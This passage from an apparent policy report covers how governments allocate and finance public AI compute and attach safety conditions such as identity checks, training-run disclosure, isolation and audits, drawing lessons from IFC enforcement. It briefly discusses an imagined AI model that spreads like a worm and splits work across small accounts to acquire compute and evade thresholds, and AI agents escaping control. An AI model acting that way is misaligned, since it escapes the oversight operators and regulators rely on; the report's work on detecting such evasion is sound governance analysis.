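Because so many users pay nothing, price cannot limit demand. Article 12b(16) requires the board to monitor how much time each type of user gets and to take "appropriate corrective action" if the shares differ greatly from demand. This could reward users who exaggerate their needs. If start-ups double their requests while universities ask only for what they need, the universities will appear to have too much time.

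The paragraph also has an odd cross-reference. The board must monitor the types of user in point (a) of Article 12b(15), but point (a) is about where users are located, while public bodies, companies and small firms appear in point (b). The board will probably monitor both, but a university that felt it was losing computing time to start-ups would have a weaker legal argument than it might expect. Gigafactories must at least send the board an audit report every January on how the Union's time was used.

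### Sharing 34 million hours

Suppose a data centre supplies 100 million GPU-hours a year and a public agency controls 34% of them. Applicants request 67 million hours, as start-ups did in Britain, but here they include universities and large companies. Reviewers sort the requests into three bands. All the figures in this example are invented except the total request, and they are in millions of GPU-hours:

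| Reviewers' score | Universities | Start-ups | Large companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| Middle | 8 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| Low | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| All requests | 24 | 28 | 15 | 67 |

With quotas, the agency gives 50% of the hours to universities, 40% to start-ups and 10% to large companies, and draws lots within each group. With a price, it charges £2 an hour, and demand falls to 34 million hours because many universities drop out. In this example, a user's ability to pay is unrelated to its score. With scored review, the agency meets every high-scoring request in full, then uses the remaining 12 million hours to meet half of each middle-band request.

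| Method | Universities | Start-ups | Large companies | High-scoring work funded | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota and lottery | 17 | 13.6 | 3.4 | About 12 | None |
| Price | 3 | 17 | 14 | About 10 | £68 million |
| Scored review | 14 | 15 | 5 | 22 | None |
| Quota, then review within each group | 17 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 22 | None |

Large companies gain most from the price. They get 93% of the hours they asked for, while universities get about 13%. The agency could give the £68 million to universities to spend on computing time, but the universities would bid up the price, and the agency would have to decide which of them got the money.

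Quotas with review do best here because every group's quota is large enough to cover its high-scoring work. But if start-ups' quota were set too low, at 20% of the hours (6.8 million), it would fall 2.2 million hours short of what their high-scoring work needs.

Review also looks good partly because the table measures project quality by the reviewers' own scores. If reviewers cannot tell good projects from bad, the agency has spent months on a process that selects no better than a lottery. With 200 applications, three reviewers for each and half a day per review, the process takes 300 days of experts' time. An agency can test its reviewers by giving computing time to a few randomly chosen low-scoring projects and comparing their results with those of higher-scoring projects two years later.

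The bank should not cut every request by the same proportion. With 34 million hours available and 67 million requested, each applicant would get 51% of what it asked for. A team that needed 300,000 hours and asked for that amount would get 152,000, while a team with the same need that asked for 600,000 would get 304,000. Because inflated requests would be rewarded, everyone would ask for double what they needed by the second year.

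### Should a development bank choose the users?

The best argument for giving a development bank a role is that a data centre needs paying customers to get built and stay open. Developers have to show lenders large commitments from buyers, and Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, reports that demand in Canada is high enough for developers to choose their customers. They can prefer an established foreign firm with strong credit to a young Canadian company. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told Scott that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price".

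A bank could help by guaranteeing part of what start-ups owe. Suppose a start-up wants £5 million of computing time and has a 20% chance of failing before it pays anything. If a bank guarantees 80% of the bill, the data centre can lose at most £1 million, and the bank's expected cost is £800,000. Canada's government promised something similar in November 2026, saying it would use backstops and advance purchases to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of compute. The country has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity today.

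Bank staff can judge well whether a start-up should get computing time, because that depends on whether it will pay. They can also check the start-up's accounts and negotiate a share in it, which a panel of scientists would struggle to do. A bank that needs its loan repaid will quickly notice idle chips.

The case against starts with the same need for repayment. If the data centre can sell time at £2 an hour, every million hours it gives to universities costs it £2 million in revenue, so a bank that chose the users would have a reason to score a borderline start-up above a borderline university.

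Owning shares adds to the conflict. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, which partners with a development bank, the British Business Bank, allocates its reserved computing time to companies it sponsors. A better start-up that it doesn't sponsor may have to find computing time elsewhere.

The case against having a bank allocate computing time is stronger for free or heavily discounted hours, where the ability to pay should not matter. The American operations centre suggests that a separate allocator is affordable. The centre costs $7 million a year, which covers training and a national portal as well as allocation, while 34 million GPU-hours are worth £68 million at the example's price of £2 an hour.

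A development bank should therefore deal with the customers who pay, by guaranteeing start-ups' bills and checking that the data centre sells enough time to repay its loan. Deciding who gets the reserved hours should stay with a research agency, apart from any safety screening. The bank will rightly worry that some reserved hours will go unused. The contract can let the operator sell any hours the agency has not assigned a week in advance, with half the proceeds credited towards the agency's next bill. Universities then keep their right to reserved time, and the agency loses money if it is slow to assign it.

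## Writing safety conditions into finance and access contracts

Even a research agency that chooses its users well can fund work that causes harm. A team with plenty of GPU-hours might release a model that helps people attack computer networks, or lose control of AI agents it is testing. A government that finances compute can therefore attach safety conditions to the money or the computing time.

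In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) warn that future models might enable people without expertise to design biological weapons, and that it is hard to predict how dangerous abilities will arise. A lender that signs a five-year contract therefore cannot base its safety conditions on what today's models can do.

Large developers have already accepted some of the safeguards a public lender might ask for. In July 2023, seven leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would protect unreleased models from theft and let outsiders test their models before release. Egan and Heim pointed out that nobody could enforce these promises. A lender could enforce similar ones by writing them into a contract, and a large firm would find it hard to call them impractical.

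### Seven conditions and four contracts

A safety condition usually has to appear in more than one contract to bind the people who use the compute. In Scotland, for example, users who buy computing time from CoreWeave have made no commitments to the National Wealth Fund. To bind them, the Fund would have to make DataVita's lease with CoreWeave require CoreWeave to include the safety condition in its user agreements.

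The table shows which contracts can include each condition. The finance agreement is between the public lender and the builder, the lease between the builder and the cloud operator, the advance purchase between a public agency and the operator, and the user agreement between the operator or agency and the user.

| Condition | What it requires | Contracts that can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The operator verifies who each user is and who controls it | Lease; advance purchase |
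| Disclosure of large training runs | The user reports a run above a set size before it starts, and the operator reports the hours used | User agreement; advance purchase |
| Pre-release testing | The developer lets qualified outsiders test a powerful model before releasing it | User agreement |
| Outside audit | Each party opens its records and controls to an independent auditor | All four |
| Incident reporting | Whoever discovers a break-in, theft or escape reports it by a deadline | Lease; advance purchase; user agreement |
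| Physical and cyber security | The builder protects the site, and the operator protects the chips and stored models | Finance agreement; lease; advance purchase |
| Isolation of risky training | The operator provides machines without an internet connection, and the user trains on them | Advance purchase; user agreement |

The finance agreement appears only twice in the last column because the builder does little of the work these conditions cover. Its main use is to require the builder to pass on the other conditions.

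A development bank should therefore publish its safety conditions while developers are still looking for tenants. When the Fund announced its guarantee, DataVita already had contracts for every megawatt, so the Fund could have added a condition for users only if CoreWeave had agreed to reopen its lease. Operators also need early notice of any isolation requirement, since building a separate network into a new cluster costs less than adding one later.

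Lawyers can draw on existing model clauses and laws. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* explains that the Australian government publishes model clauses for buying AI, and buyers choose among them based on how they will use the AI and the risks involved. California's Senate Bill 53, the law behind the CalCompute plan, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. A contract could use the same deadlines, so that a firm covered by both would write one report.

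### How compute became a point of control

The idea of using compute to oversee AI developers borrows from banking. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify their largest customers, as banks must verify theirs. The companies would keep records, report customers that matched a high-risk profile and refuse service to those the government had barred.

Egan and Heim's proposal applied to customers whose total number of calculations exceeded a threshold. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into calculations, so they could measure this total without reading the customer's data. They also argued that cloud access is easier to control than chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot take back a chip after export.

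In a footnote to their paper, Egan and Heim imagined an AI model that spread like a computer worm and tried to acquire more compute for itself, and they wanted providers to confirm that every customer was a real legal entity. A threshold would miss such a model if it split its work across many small accounts, so operators should check small accounts too.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that compute is easier to oversee than data or human skill because chips are physical objects that officials can identify and count, and because their supply chain has several bottlenecks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how cloud companies could secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules by cutting off access.

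Lawmakers adopted the compute threshold more readily than the customer checks. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and three months later his commerce department proposed requiring cloud companies to check their customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised that rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's law applies above 10²⁶. These laws use compute to decide which developers have safety duties, but give cloud companies and lenders almost no role in checking that developers meet those duties.

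GPU-hours make these thresholds easier to compare with public programmes. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so one GPU-hour is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations. The table assumes that every hour is on an H100:

| Computing time | GPU-hours | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Average project approved in India | 39,000 | 6 × 10²² |
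| Average start-up request in the UK | 335,000 | 5 × 10²³ |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 7 million | 10²⁵ |
| California's threshold | 70 million | 10²⁶ |
| A whole year of the smallest first-phase EU gigafactory | 219 million | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Most users of public compute are far below both thresholds. The average Indian project would need about 180 times as many hours to reach the EU threshold. But a single customer using all 25,000 of that gigafactory's chips could pass the EU threshold in 12 days and California's in four months.

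### Where control through compute is weak

Customer checks suit a company that rents thousands of chips for months. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that they work less well for inference (running a finished model), because the requests are small, extremely numerous and often sent by other programs. The paper also cites an argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. A group that wants to misuse such a model can run it on its own machines.

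Closer monitoring could catch some misuse that identity checks miss, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds obstacles to each approach. Critics have judged customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. Automated inspection of customers' activity may be too expensive or legally difficult at the necessary scale. Monitoring for unusual amounts of inference avoids reading anyone's data, but someone searching for software flaws to exploit may not use enough computing time to stand out.

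Confidentiality matters to honest users too. Cloud companies encrypt customers' work and promise to keep it private. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, considers what would happen if governments made these companies look beyond billing records. A drug company might well pay more to go elsewhere than let an operator examine its research.

A lender should base its conditions on facts the operator can already record: who the customer is, how many compute hours it used and whether its machines had an internet connection. New hardware might one day make it possible to verify what a chip has been used for without revealing the data, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that existing policies assume such controls are feasible without demonstrating it. Conditions that depend on a model's behaviour, such as pre-release testing, have to bind the developer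 directly.

### What the EU asks of its gigafactories

The EU attaches more conditions to public compute than anyone else in this comparison, but most of them protect Europe from foreign interference. Article 12b(17) of the Council of the European Union's regulation requires public contributions to come with conditions that protect "the Union's strategic interests". The hosting agreement must allow "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the gigafactory and set rules for users from outside the EU. Paragraph 17 lists 13 items for the agreement to cover, including liability and audits of computing time, but none mentions testing models or reporting large training runs.

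Article 12b(18) gives the public governance body vetoes over foreign customers, new owners and changes of purpose. These vetoes also depend on who the customer or owner is, or on the purpose of the whole facility. A Chinese company that wanted to train a chatbot could need approval, while a French company training a far more dangerous model would not. The article's reference to "security" might be broad enough to cover a model that could help attack a power grid, but training such a model would not by itself trigger a veto.

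EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) also require the gigafactory to screen access requests across its entire capacity. This requirement covers hyperscalers too, although Open Future noted that they can avoid the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the facility. If Microsoft rented half the chips and resold the time, the screening would still have to cover Microsoft's own customers. The public governance body will monitor the types of user and how the gigafactory screens them, but it may only "suggest" improvements.

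This is close to what Egan and Heim proposed, but their scheme starts from how much compute a customer uses, whereas the EU's focuses on whether the customer threatens European interests. The operator could combine the two at little extra cost, because it will know who the customer is and how many hours the customer has bought.

The specifications mostly rely on existing law for model safety. Each project must comply with the AI Act, and bidders must describe their cybersecurity. The services for public users may also include "AI guardrails" and auditing tools. But bidders earn no points for testing models before release or for disclosing large training runs. Security and user screening share one criterion with customer support, worth 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40% of the first part of the evaluation, so this criterion is worth 6% of that part. A bidder needs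 9 of the 15 points, so it could make up for weak screening with strong customer support.

The tender does reward bidders who can isolate sensitive work, such as defence research, to keep outsiders away from it. Isolating risky training is meant to keep an AI system from getting out, but an operator could use much of the same equipment for this if the operator also blocked outgoing connections.

In June 2026, EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) previewed further contract terms, which were not yet binding. Contractors would have to keep all data in the EU and could not move chips elsewhere without permission. Those that bought American chips would also have to comply with US restrictions on their use. That last term is hard to reconcile with the tender's requirement that gigafactories be immune to interference from foreign laws. It also shows that a country that controls the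 supply of chips can impose conditions on compute without lending anything.

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* says that AI technologies developed in the gigafactories "will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics". The AI Act supports part of this by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. But these duties may not cover a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking.

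EuroHPC would find it hard to add major new duties to the first contracts now, because bidders have based their prices on the published documents. It could more easily add them for the Union's own computing time, because its governing board still decides the conditions of use. The board could require large users to report their training runs and share their test results. Each member state could do the same with its own computing time. These rules would not cover commercial customers, who will use most of the machine.

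### American chip grants and export loans

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 shows that companies will accept strict conditions for enough money. It provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. A company that takes a grant may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China or certain other countries for ten years. If it does, the government can demand the whole grant back. Companies that received more than $150 million also had to share some of any unexpectedly high profits with the government and provide a plan for their workers' childcare.

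TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, accepted these terms for a grant of up to $6.6 billion towards factories costing more than $65 billion. Public money covering about a tenth of the cost was enough to influence where the company could expand for a decade. But the conditions cover where and how companies make chips, not the safety of the AI models that customers train on those chips.

The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) is a closer comparison for a development bank, since it makes and guarantees loans to help foreigners buy American goods. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that EXIM is allowed to have up to $135 billion outstanding and has used about $34 billion, so it could support more than $100 billion of AI exports. Companies have to apply as a group and offer a complete package of chips, data centre equipment, cloud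 services and software.

President Trump's order creating the programme also requires each package to include measures to secure AI models and to comply with export controls. These rules may help stop thieves and hostile governments from obtaining a model, but they do not require anyone to test what it can do. The Next Web describes a planned 90-day disclosure framework for new models as the domestic counterpart to the export programme, but that framework was to be voluntary and not linked to EXIM's loans.

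| Public money | Main conditions | Conditions on the safety of models |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | User screening, European control, cybersecurity | Compliance with the AI Act |
| CHIPS Act grants | Limits on expansion in China, profit sharing | None |
| EXIM loans for AI exports | A complete American package, cybersecurity, export controls | None announced |

EXIM could add a safety review to its existing procedures. Its charter already requires it to consider the environmental effects of large projects, so staff are used to asking questions that have little to do with repayment. The charter was due for renewal in 2026, with a proposal to raise the lending limit to $205 billion. Lawmakers could ask for a safety review in return for agreeing to a higher limit. They would also have to consider that foreign buyers can choose Chinese equipment if the American conditions are too burdensome.

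### When is the subsidy worth the conditions?

A user gains from accepting the conditions if the subsidy is worth more than the cost of complying:

hours used × (price elsewhere − subsidised price) > cost of compliance

Suppose computing time costs £2 an hour elsewhere and £1 from a public programme. The other figures in this table are invented:

| User | Hours a year | Subsidy | Cost of compliance | Better off accepting? |
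|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team, basic checks | 40,000 | £40,000 | £10,000 | Yes |
| Start-up, basic checks and security | 335,000 | £335,000 | £100,000 | Yes |
| Same start-up, with full testing and an outside audit | 335,000 | £335,000 | £500,000 | No |
| Leading laboratory, full conditions and a two-month delay | 70 million | £70 million | £105 million | No |

Testing and paperwork cost the laboratory £5 million, and releasing its model two months late costs it another £100 million in lost revenue. A government that wants pre-release testing can therefore do more to win acceptance by promising a result in two weeks than by slightly increasing the subsidy.

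The programme's bargaining power also depends on market prices. If the price elsewhere falls by 25% a year while the public price stays at £1, the start-up's subsidy drops from £335,000 in the first year to about £168,000 in the second and £42,000 in the third. By then, complying with even the basic conditions costs the start-up more than the subsidy is worth. If the public price were instead set at half the market price, the start-up would still receive a subsidy of about £188,000 in the third year.

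A shortage has the opposite effect. A start-up that cannot find chips elsewhere must choose between the public offer and no computing time, so it may accept conditions that cost it more than the price difference. A government should not ask for too much during a shortage, because users will leave as soon as they have another choice.

The calculation is harder when one company gets the subsidy and another bears the cost. If a guarantee cut the interest on DataVita's £252.5 million loan by one percentage point, DataVita would save about £2.5 million a year before paying any fee. But CoreWeave would do most of the user checks, and would want lower rent in return. A condition is affordable only if the saving covers all the companies' costs and each company that bears a cost gets a share of the saving. By the same reasoning, if commercial lenders would have charged Naver one percentage point more,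 Korea's loan would justify about 4 billion won a year in compliance costs.

Someone who plans to misuse a model risks getting caught by an identity check and will gladly pay £2 an hour to avoid it. The conditions can keep public money out of that person's hands, but stopping the project requires a rule that covers private compute too.

### Leading laboratories can go elsewhere

The companies most likely to build dangerous models are the least likely to need a subsidy. No development bank can offer a discount that matters much to Amazon or Microsoft. If conditions apply only to subsidised compute hours, they will mostly bind universities and start-ups whose models are well behind the leading ones.

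This objection is largely right about subsidised compute hours, but less so about publicly financed data centres. A condition that covers a whole data centre can reach companies that would never apply for a research grant. CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI, for example, and the EU expects hyperscalers to rent part of its gigafactories. Such companies could move to another data centre, but they might not want to if this one had power and chips available immediately.

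Smaller developers can also do harm, because they can train a powerful open-weight model further for a dangerous purpose with far less computing time than its original developer needed. The public has a good reason not to pay for that, even if leading laboratories pose a greater risk. Still, a government concerned mainly with frontier models should put its effort into legislation and treat conditions on finance as a supplement.

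### Can a bank judge AI safety?

A credit officer cannot tell whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, but a bank can ask for evidence from people who can. When KfW subsidises an energy-saving renovation, for instance, it relies on a qualified energy consultant to confirm that the building meets the standard. Similarly, a finance or access contract can name an acceptable tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and the bank can check that the test was done and that the developer has dealt with any serious findings.

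A lender could ask developers in Europe for copies of some paperwork they already have instead of designing its own questionnaire. The transparency chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a standard form for documenting a model. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers who sign it to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful models.

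Safety conditions work only as well as the standards behind the evidence for meeting them, and standards for auditing AI developers are much less settled than those for auditing company accounts. A certificate could give a bank false confidence, or give a minister an excuse after an accident. For now, a bank should put more weight on conditions that can be checked with simple evidence, such as isolation and incident reports, and be cautious about what a successful test proves.

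### When the state is both investor and rule-maker

A government that owns part of a company loses money if its own safety rules delay the company's product. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely with CHIPS Act grants it had not yet paid out. As part of the deal, it gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion of grants it had already paid and to share in Intel's profits. Officials may have had good reasons, since Intel was in trouble and investors disliked the uncertainty, but critics of governments acting as both regulator and shareholder would expect such concessions.

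The British science ministry faces a similar conflict, because it contains both the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. If the institute found a serious problem in a model from a company the unit backs, the ministry would have a financial reason to hope the problem was small. There is no evidence that this conflict has influenced any of the institute's tests.

Ministers could also use safety as a pretext, for example by writing a condition that only their favourite company meets, or by threatening to withdraw computing time from a developer that criticised the government. This would be easier to do through a contract than through a law, because the parties can agree a contract in private, without parliament's approval.

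It would be best for the bank to copy its safety rules from a law or a published standard, apply them equally to companies in which the state owns shares, and let a regulator outside the investing ministry decide whether a firm has complied. Any waiver should be public, with reasons. The state will still be both lender and lawmaker, but governments accept this when a public bank finances a factory that must obey pollution limits.

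### Do conditions hurt small users most?

A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and security staff over many more hours of compute than a small team can. If compliance costs £20,000 a year, it adds £2 to each hour for a team using 10,000 hours, which doubles a £2 price. For a company using 10 million hours, it adds a fifth of a penny. Uniform conditions would therefore drive away the researchers that public compute is meant to help and barely affect large companies.

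Conditions that increase with use avoid most of this. The tiers below are one possible version, with the highest starting at the EU's threshold for systemic risk:

| Public GPU-hours a year | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | Identity check; incident reporting |
| 50,000 to 1 million | The same, plus basic cybersecurity |
| 1 million to 7 million | The same, plus advance notice of large training runs |
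| Over 7 million | The same, plus pre-release testing, an outside audit and isolated training where the risk justifies it |

The average Indian project would be in the lowest tier and the average British start-up request in the second. In both cases, the applicant could probably comply without hiring anyone.

The duties in each contract tier matter more than the tier's label. The EU's model clauses for public purchases of AI come in a high-risk and a light version, but both contain the same 12-step framework for managing risk, according to the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement*. A three-person company would get little relief from a light contract that kept all 12 steps.

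A developer can evade tiers based on hours by splitting a large run between several companies or cloud providers, so the agency should add up the hours of companies under common ownership and compare records with other providers. Some projects are dangerous even if they need few hours, such as training a model to design viruses or to break into computers. The agency should ask about those subjects on its application form and put any project that involves them in the highest tier.

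The operator can also do much of the safety work once for all users. If it spends £2 million a year on identity checks, security and an isolated cluster, and spreads the cost over 34 million public GPU-hours, each hour costs about 6p more. The agency could pay that as part of its advance purchase, and a university team would get the protection without arranging it.

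## Checking and enforcing the conditions

An agency that pays a data centre operator 6p an hour for safety work still has to check whether the operator does it. Public lenders have little experience of checking AI safety conditions, but they have attached environmental and social conditions to loans since the 1990s. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances companies in developing countries, has the most useful record. Its borrowers are private firms, like most data centre builders.

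### From screening to remedy

The best account of how the IFC enforces its standards is the External Review Team's *External Review of IFC/MIGA E&S Accountability, including CAO’s Role and Effectiveness* (2020), which six outside experts wrote for the IFC's board. The table sets out the procedure and suggests an equivalent for compute:

| Step | What the IFC does | What a compute lender or agency could do |
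|---|---|---|
| Screening | Sorts projects by how much harm they could cause | Sort users by the hours and subject of their work |
| Action plan | Agrees improvements and deadlines with the client | Give the operator a date for finishing an isolated cluster |
| Covenant | Writes the standards into the loan contract and can hold back money until the client meets them | Require the builder to pass conditions on to the operator and users |
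| Supervision | Reads a yearly report and visits the riskier sites | Collect usage records every month and inspect without notice |
| Complaint | Lets people who say they were harmed go to an independent office | Take reports from the staff of operators and users |
| Remedy | Presses the client to repair the harm | Suspend computing time or withhold payment |

More than 100 banks and agencies have adopted the IFC's standards, so private lenders evidently find them workable. Their weak point is timing, because clients may meet them "within a reasonable period of time" and the IFC had no criteria for what was reasonable. The Review Team wanted the IFC to list the requirements that a client must meet before approval. For a data centre, that list should include identity checks and network isolation, because an operator that promises them for next year may already have dangerous work running on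 its machines.

Supervision can also be infrequent. IFC staff may visit a low-risk site only once every three years, by which time a data centre's chips have lost much of their value.

### What happened after investigators found fault

The World Bank created the first complaints body of this kind, the Inspection Panel, in 1993. The Bank had faced fierce criticism over a dam project on India's Narmada River that involved resettling more than 120,000 people, and the US Congress was threatening to cut off funding. An internal task force had also found an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for pushing through as many projects as possible. The Panel investigates whether Bank staff followed the Bank's own policies.

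Complaints reveal only some failures. The External Review Team notes that people may stay silent because they distrust the company or fear retaliation, and may not learn that a public lender was involved until its loan has ended.

The IFC resisted having a complaints body until 1999, when the World Bank Group set up the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). CAO can mediate between companies and the people who complain about them, or investigate whether the IFC broke its own rules. Mediation has the better record. It fully or partly resolved about 75% of the cases that went through it between 2013 and 2019, though companies that agree to mediation are probably more willing to settle.

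The IFC rarely fixed the problems that investigations found. The Review Team had monitoring results for 16 projects where CAO had found the IFC at fault. The IFC's response was satisfactory in two, partly satisfactory in six and unsatisfactory in eight. The IFC did somewhat better at changing its general procedures, with a satisfactory response in four of 15 cases.

These figures are good evidence that a lender can confirm a breach and still leave the damage in place. They do not show how many IFC projects break the rules, since CAO's open cases covered only 1.2% of the IFC's projects. CAO also graded the responses itself, often over the IFC's objections.

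The Review Team traces much of this to a mismatch in all such bodies, which investigate the lender but expect the borrower to pay for remedies. The borrower may answer that the lender approved its plans, and the lender may answer that it cannot force the borrower to act. When the IFC disagreed with CAO's findings, it did not pursue remedies. A compute contract should therefore name the person whose finding triggers a penalty.

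Investigations were also slow, taking an average of 782 working days, or about three years, from complaint to final report. CAO's rules allowed 45 working days to decide whether to investigate, but the decision took 129. Another 137 passed between the draft report and publication. By then the borrower had often repaid its loan.

A staff shortage caused part of the delay, since CAO's investigators handled 63% of its cases with 23.5% of its resources. Unlike the IFC, people who complained could not comment on draft reports. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to this in a 2017 study that the Review Team cites.

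The boards have since changed the system. Under a policy that took effect in July 2021, CAO reports to them instead of to the World Bank's president. CAO's *External Reviews & Effectiveness Assessments* describes a 2026 review that is examining how well the policy works, including its timelines and the action plans that managers write after an investigation. In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) announced that CAO and the Inspection Panel would merge. Campaigners still doubt that the merged body will be independent, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026).

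### The Tata Mundra power plant

In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat, India. The loan contract required the owner, a company in the Tata group, to meet the IFC's environmental standards.

The plant's design sent warm cooling water back to the sea through an open channel. The IFC's rules allowed this water to be at most 3°C warmer than the surrounding sea. The planned temperatures were well above that, though legal in India. The Review Team reports that nobody told the company it would exceed the IFC's limit.

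An association of fishworkers complained to CAO in June 2011 about lost fish, polluted air and displacement. CAO finished its investigation in 2013 and found that the IFC had supervised the project inadequately. The IFC produced an action plan but did not complete it.

The Asian Development Bank had lent to the same plant and faced a similar complaint. The Review Team judged the bank's remedies more effective and credited a committee of its board, which insisted on a proper action plan and followed it up. This is only one case, but the borrower was the same, so the difference probably lay with the lenders.

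Local farmers and fishermen also sued the IFC in Washington in 2015, alleging that it had negligently paid out the money without making sure the plant met the standards. The lower courts dismissed the case because international organisations had almost complete immunity. The case note *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019) explains that the US Supreme Court disagreed in February 2019, ruling that such organisations have only the immunity of a foreign government, which people can sue over some commercial activities.

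The villagers still lost, because an American court can hear such a case only if the commercial activity at its core took place in the United States. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that the core of this case was the running of the plant in India, even if the plant could not have been built without the IFC's money. The Supreme Court declined in April 2022 to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. No court ever decided whether the IFC had been negligent.

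CAO closed its own case on 2 October 2025, more than 14 years after the complaint (CAO's *India*). The company had repaid the loan in 2018. According to the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian campaign group, CAO accepted that the continuing harm was "likely attributable to the IFC-financed project" but thought the IFC was unlikely ever to finish its plan.

A national development bank usually has no immunity in its own country's courts, so people harmed by a data centre there could sue the bank more easily. They would still have to show that it owed them a duty. Repayment matters more, because it ended the IFC's influence while the harm continued. A compute lender should put its safety conditions in a separate contract that stays in force for a fixed number of years, even if the borrower repays the loan early.

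### Lending through other banks

More than half of the IFC's new long-term investment goes to banks, funds and other intermediaries, which pass the money on. The IFC relies on them to check the final borrowers, much as a compute lender would rely on a cloud operator to check its users.

In 2012 CAO audited 188 of these investments, involving 63 intermediaries (CAO's *Multi-Regional*). The IFC had mostly followed its own procedures, which required each intermediary to set up a system for managing environmental and social risk. But the IFC had no way to determine whether those systems prevented harm. The research institute IISD reported no improvement in about 60% of the cases the auditors examined at the final borrower.

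One of the intermediaries was Ficohsa, a Honduran bank. Its third-largest client was Dinant, a palm oil company accused of involvement in killing, kidnapping and evicting farmers. CAO found that the IFC had left serious allegations out of its documents on Ficohsa, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Accountability mechanism strongly criticises IFC loan to Honduran bank* (2014). The IFC had also agreed to lend Dinant $30 million directly, so it was exposed to the company both directly and through Ficohsa. Similarly, a developer that a research agency turned away could rent the same machines through a reseller.

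The IFC responded to the audit by hiring more specialists, increasing its environmental and social staff working on intermediaries from 14 in 2011 to 30 by 2025. It also started to restrict its loans to specific purposes, such as lending to small firms, and by 2018 about 95% of its loans to intermediaries were restricted in this way. Its high-risk investments in intermediaries fell from 80 in the six years to June 2018 to 20 in the next six.

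In its last report on the subject, CAO (2025) reviewed 25 recent investments, deliberately including many risky ones. The IFC had set the right requirements in 23 of them. But in most cases where its full standards applied, it did not keep enough information to show what was happening at the final borrower. The limits on how intermediaries could use the IFC's money were "not working as intended" because the IFC could not properly trace the funds. CAO found no intermediary openly misusing them.

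The IFC has disputed some of this criticism. In response to an earlier report, it promised to act on the relevant findings but argued that CAO had used an unrepresentative sample and the wrong benchmarks (IFC 2017). The objection about the sample is fair, because CAO did not choose the 38 investments in that report to represent the whole portfolio. The 25 in its last report have the same limit, so neither sample can show how common a problem is. But the objection does not explain why the IFC lacked records for risky investments, where it needed them most.

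Private equity funds did better. The IFC often reviewed a fund's investments before the fund made them, and received fuller reports afterwards. A compute agency could copy this by reviewing the few largest training runs before they start and leaving the operator to check everyone else.

CAO also noticed that when loans are limited to safe purposes, a bank with few specialists may assign them to the low-risk loans that the IFC funds and neglect its riskier clients. Similarly, if safety conditions cover only public GPU-hours, a data centre's staff could check universities carefully while neglecting a commercial customer that is training a much more powerful model.

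### Three contracts away

A lender that finances a data centre builder may be three contracts away from the person training a model, as the National Wealth Fund is in Scotland. If each contract has an 80% chance of including a safety condition in full, the chance that all three include it is about 51%. If the user rents from a reseller, a fourth contract lowers that chance to about 41%.

The lender can shorten this chain by getting the right to enforce the condition itself. English and Scots law both allow a contract to give this right to someone who did not sign it, so the lender could require every user agreement to name the research agency. The agency could then act against a user even if the operator chose not to.

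A compute lender also needs a right to inspect. The IFC could visit its intermediaries' projects only where it had negotiated access. Its contracts normally let CAO see a client's records and interview its staff, but clients sometimes got this clause changed or argued that a confidentiality agreement overrode it. A compute lender should publish a standard inspection clause and refuse to negotiate it.

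People outside the chain may not know that public money is involved. Before 2012, CAO had received only one complaint about a project financed through an intermediary. It has since accepted 31, perhaps partly because the IFC now discloses more of these projects. People harmed by an AI model are even less likely to know where the developer trained it. An engineer who sees an operator skip its identity checks is a more likely source of complaints, so contracts should protect staff who report breaches.

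### What an operator can see

Data centre operators can measure some things far better than environmental inspectors can. Their billing records cover every chip-hour, whereas a factory's owners may hide pollution between inspections.

| Question | What the operator's records show | What else the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the user? | The account holder and who pays | Proof of who controls the company |
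| How large was the run? | The number of chips and hours | Records from other providers |
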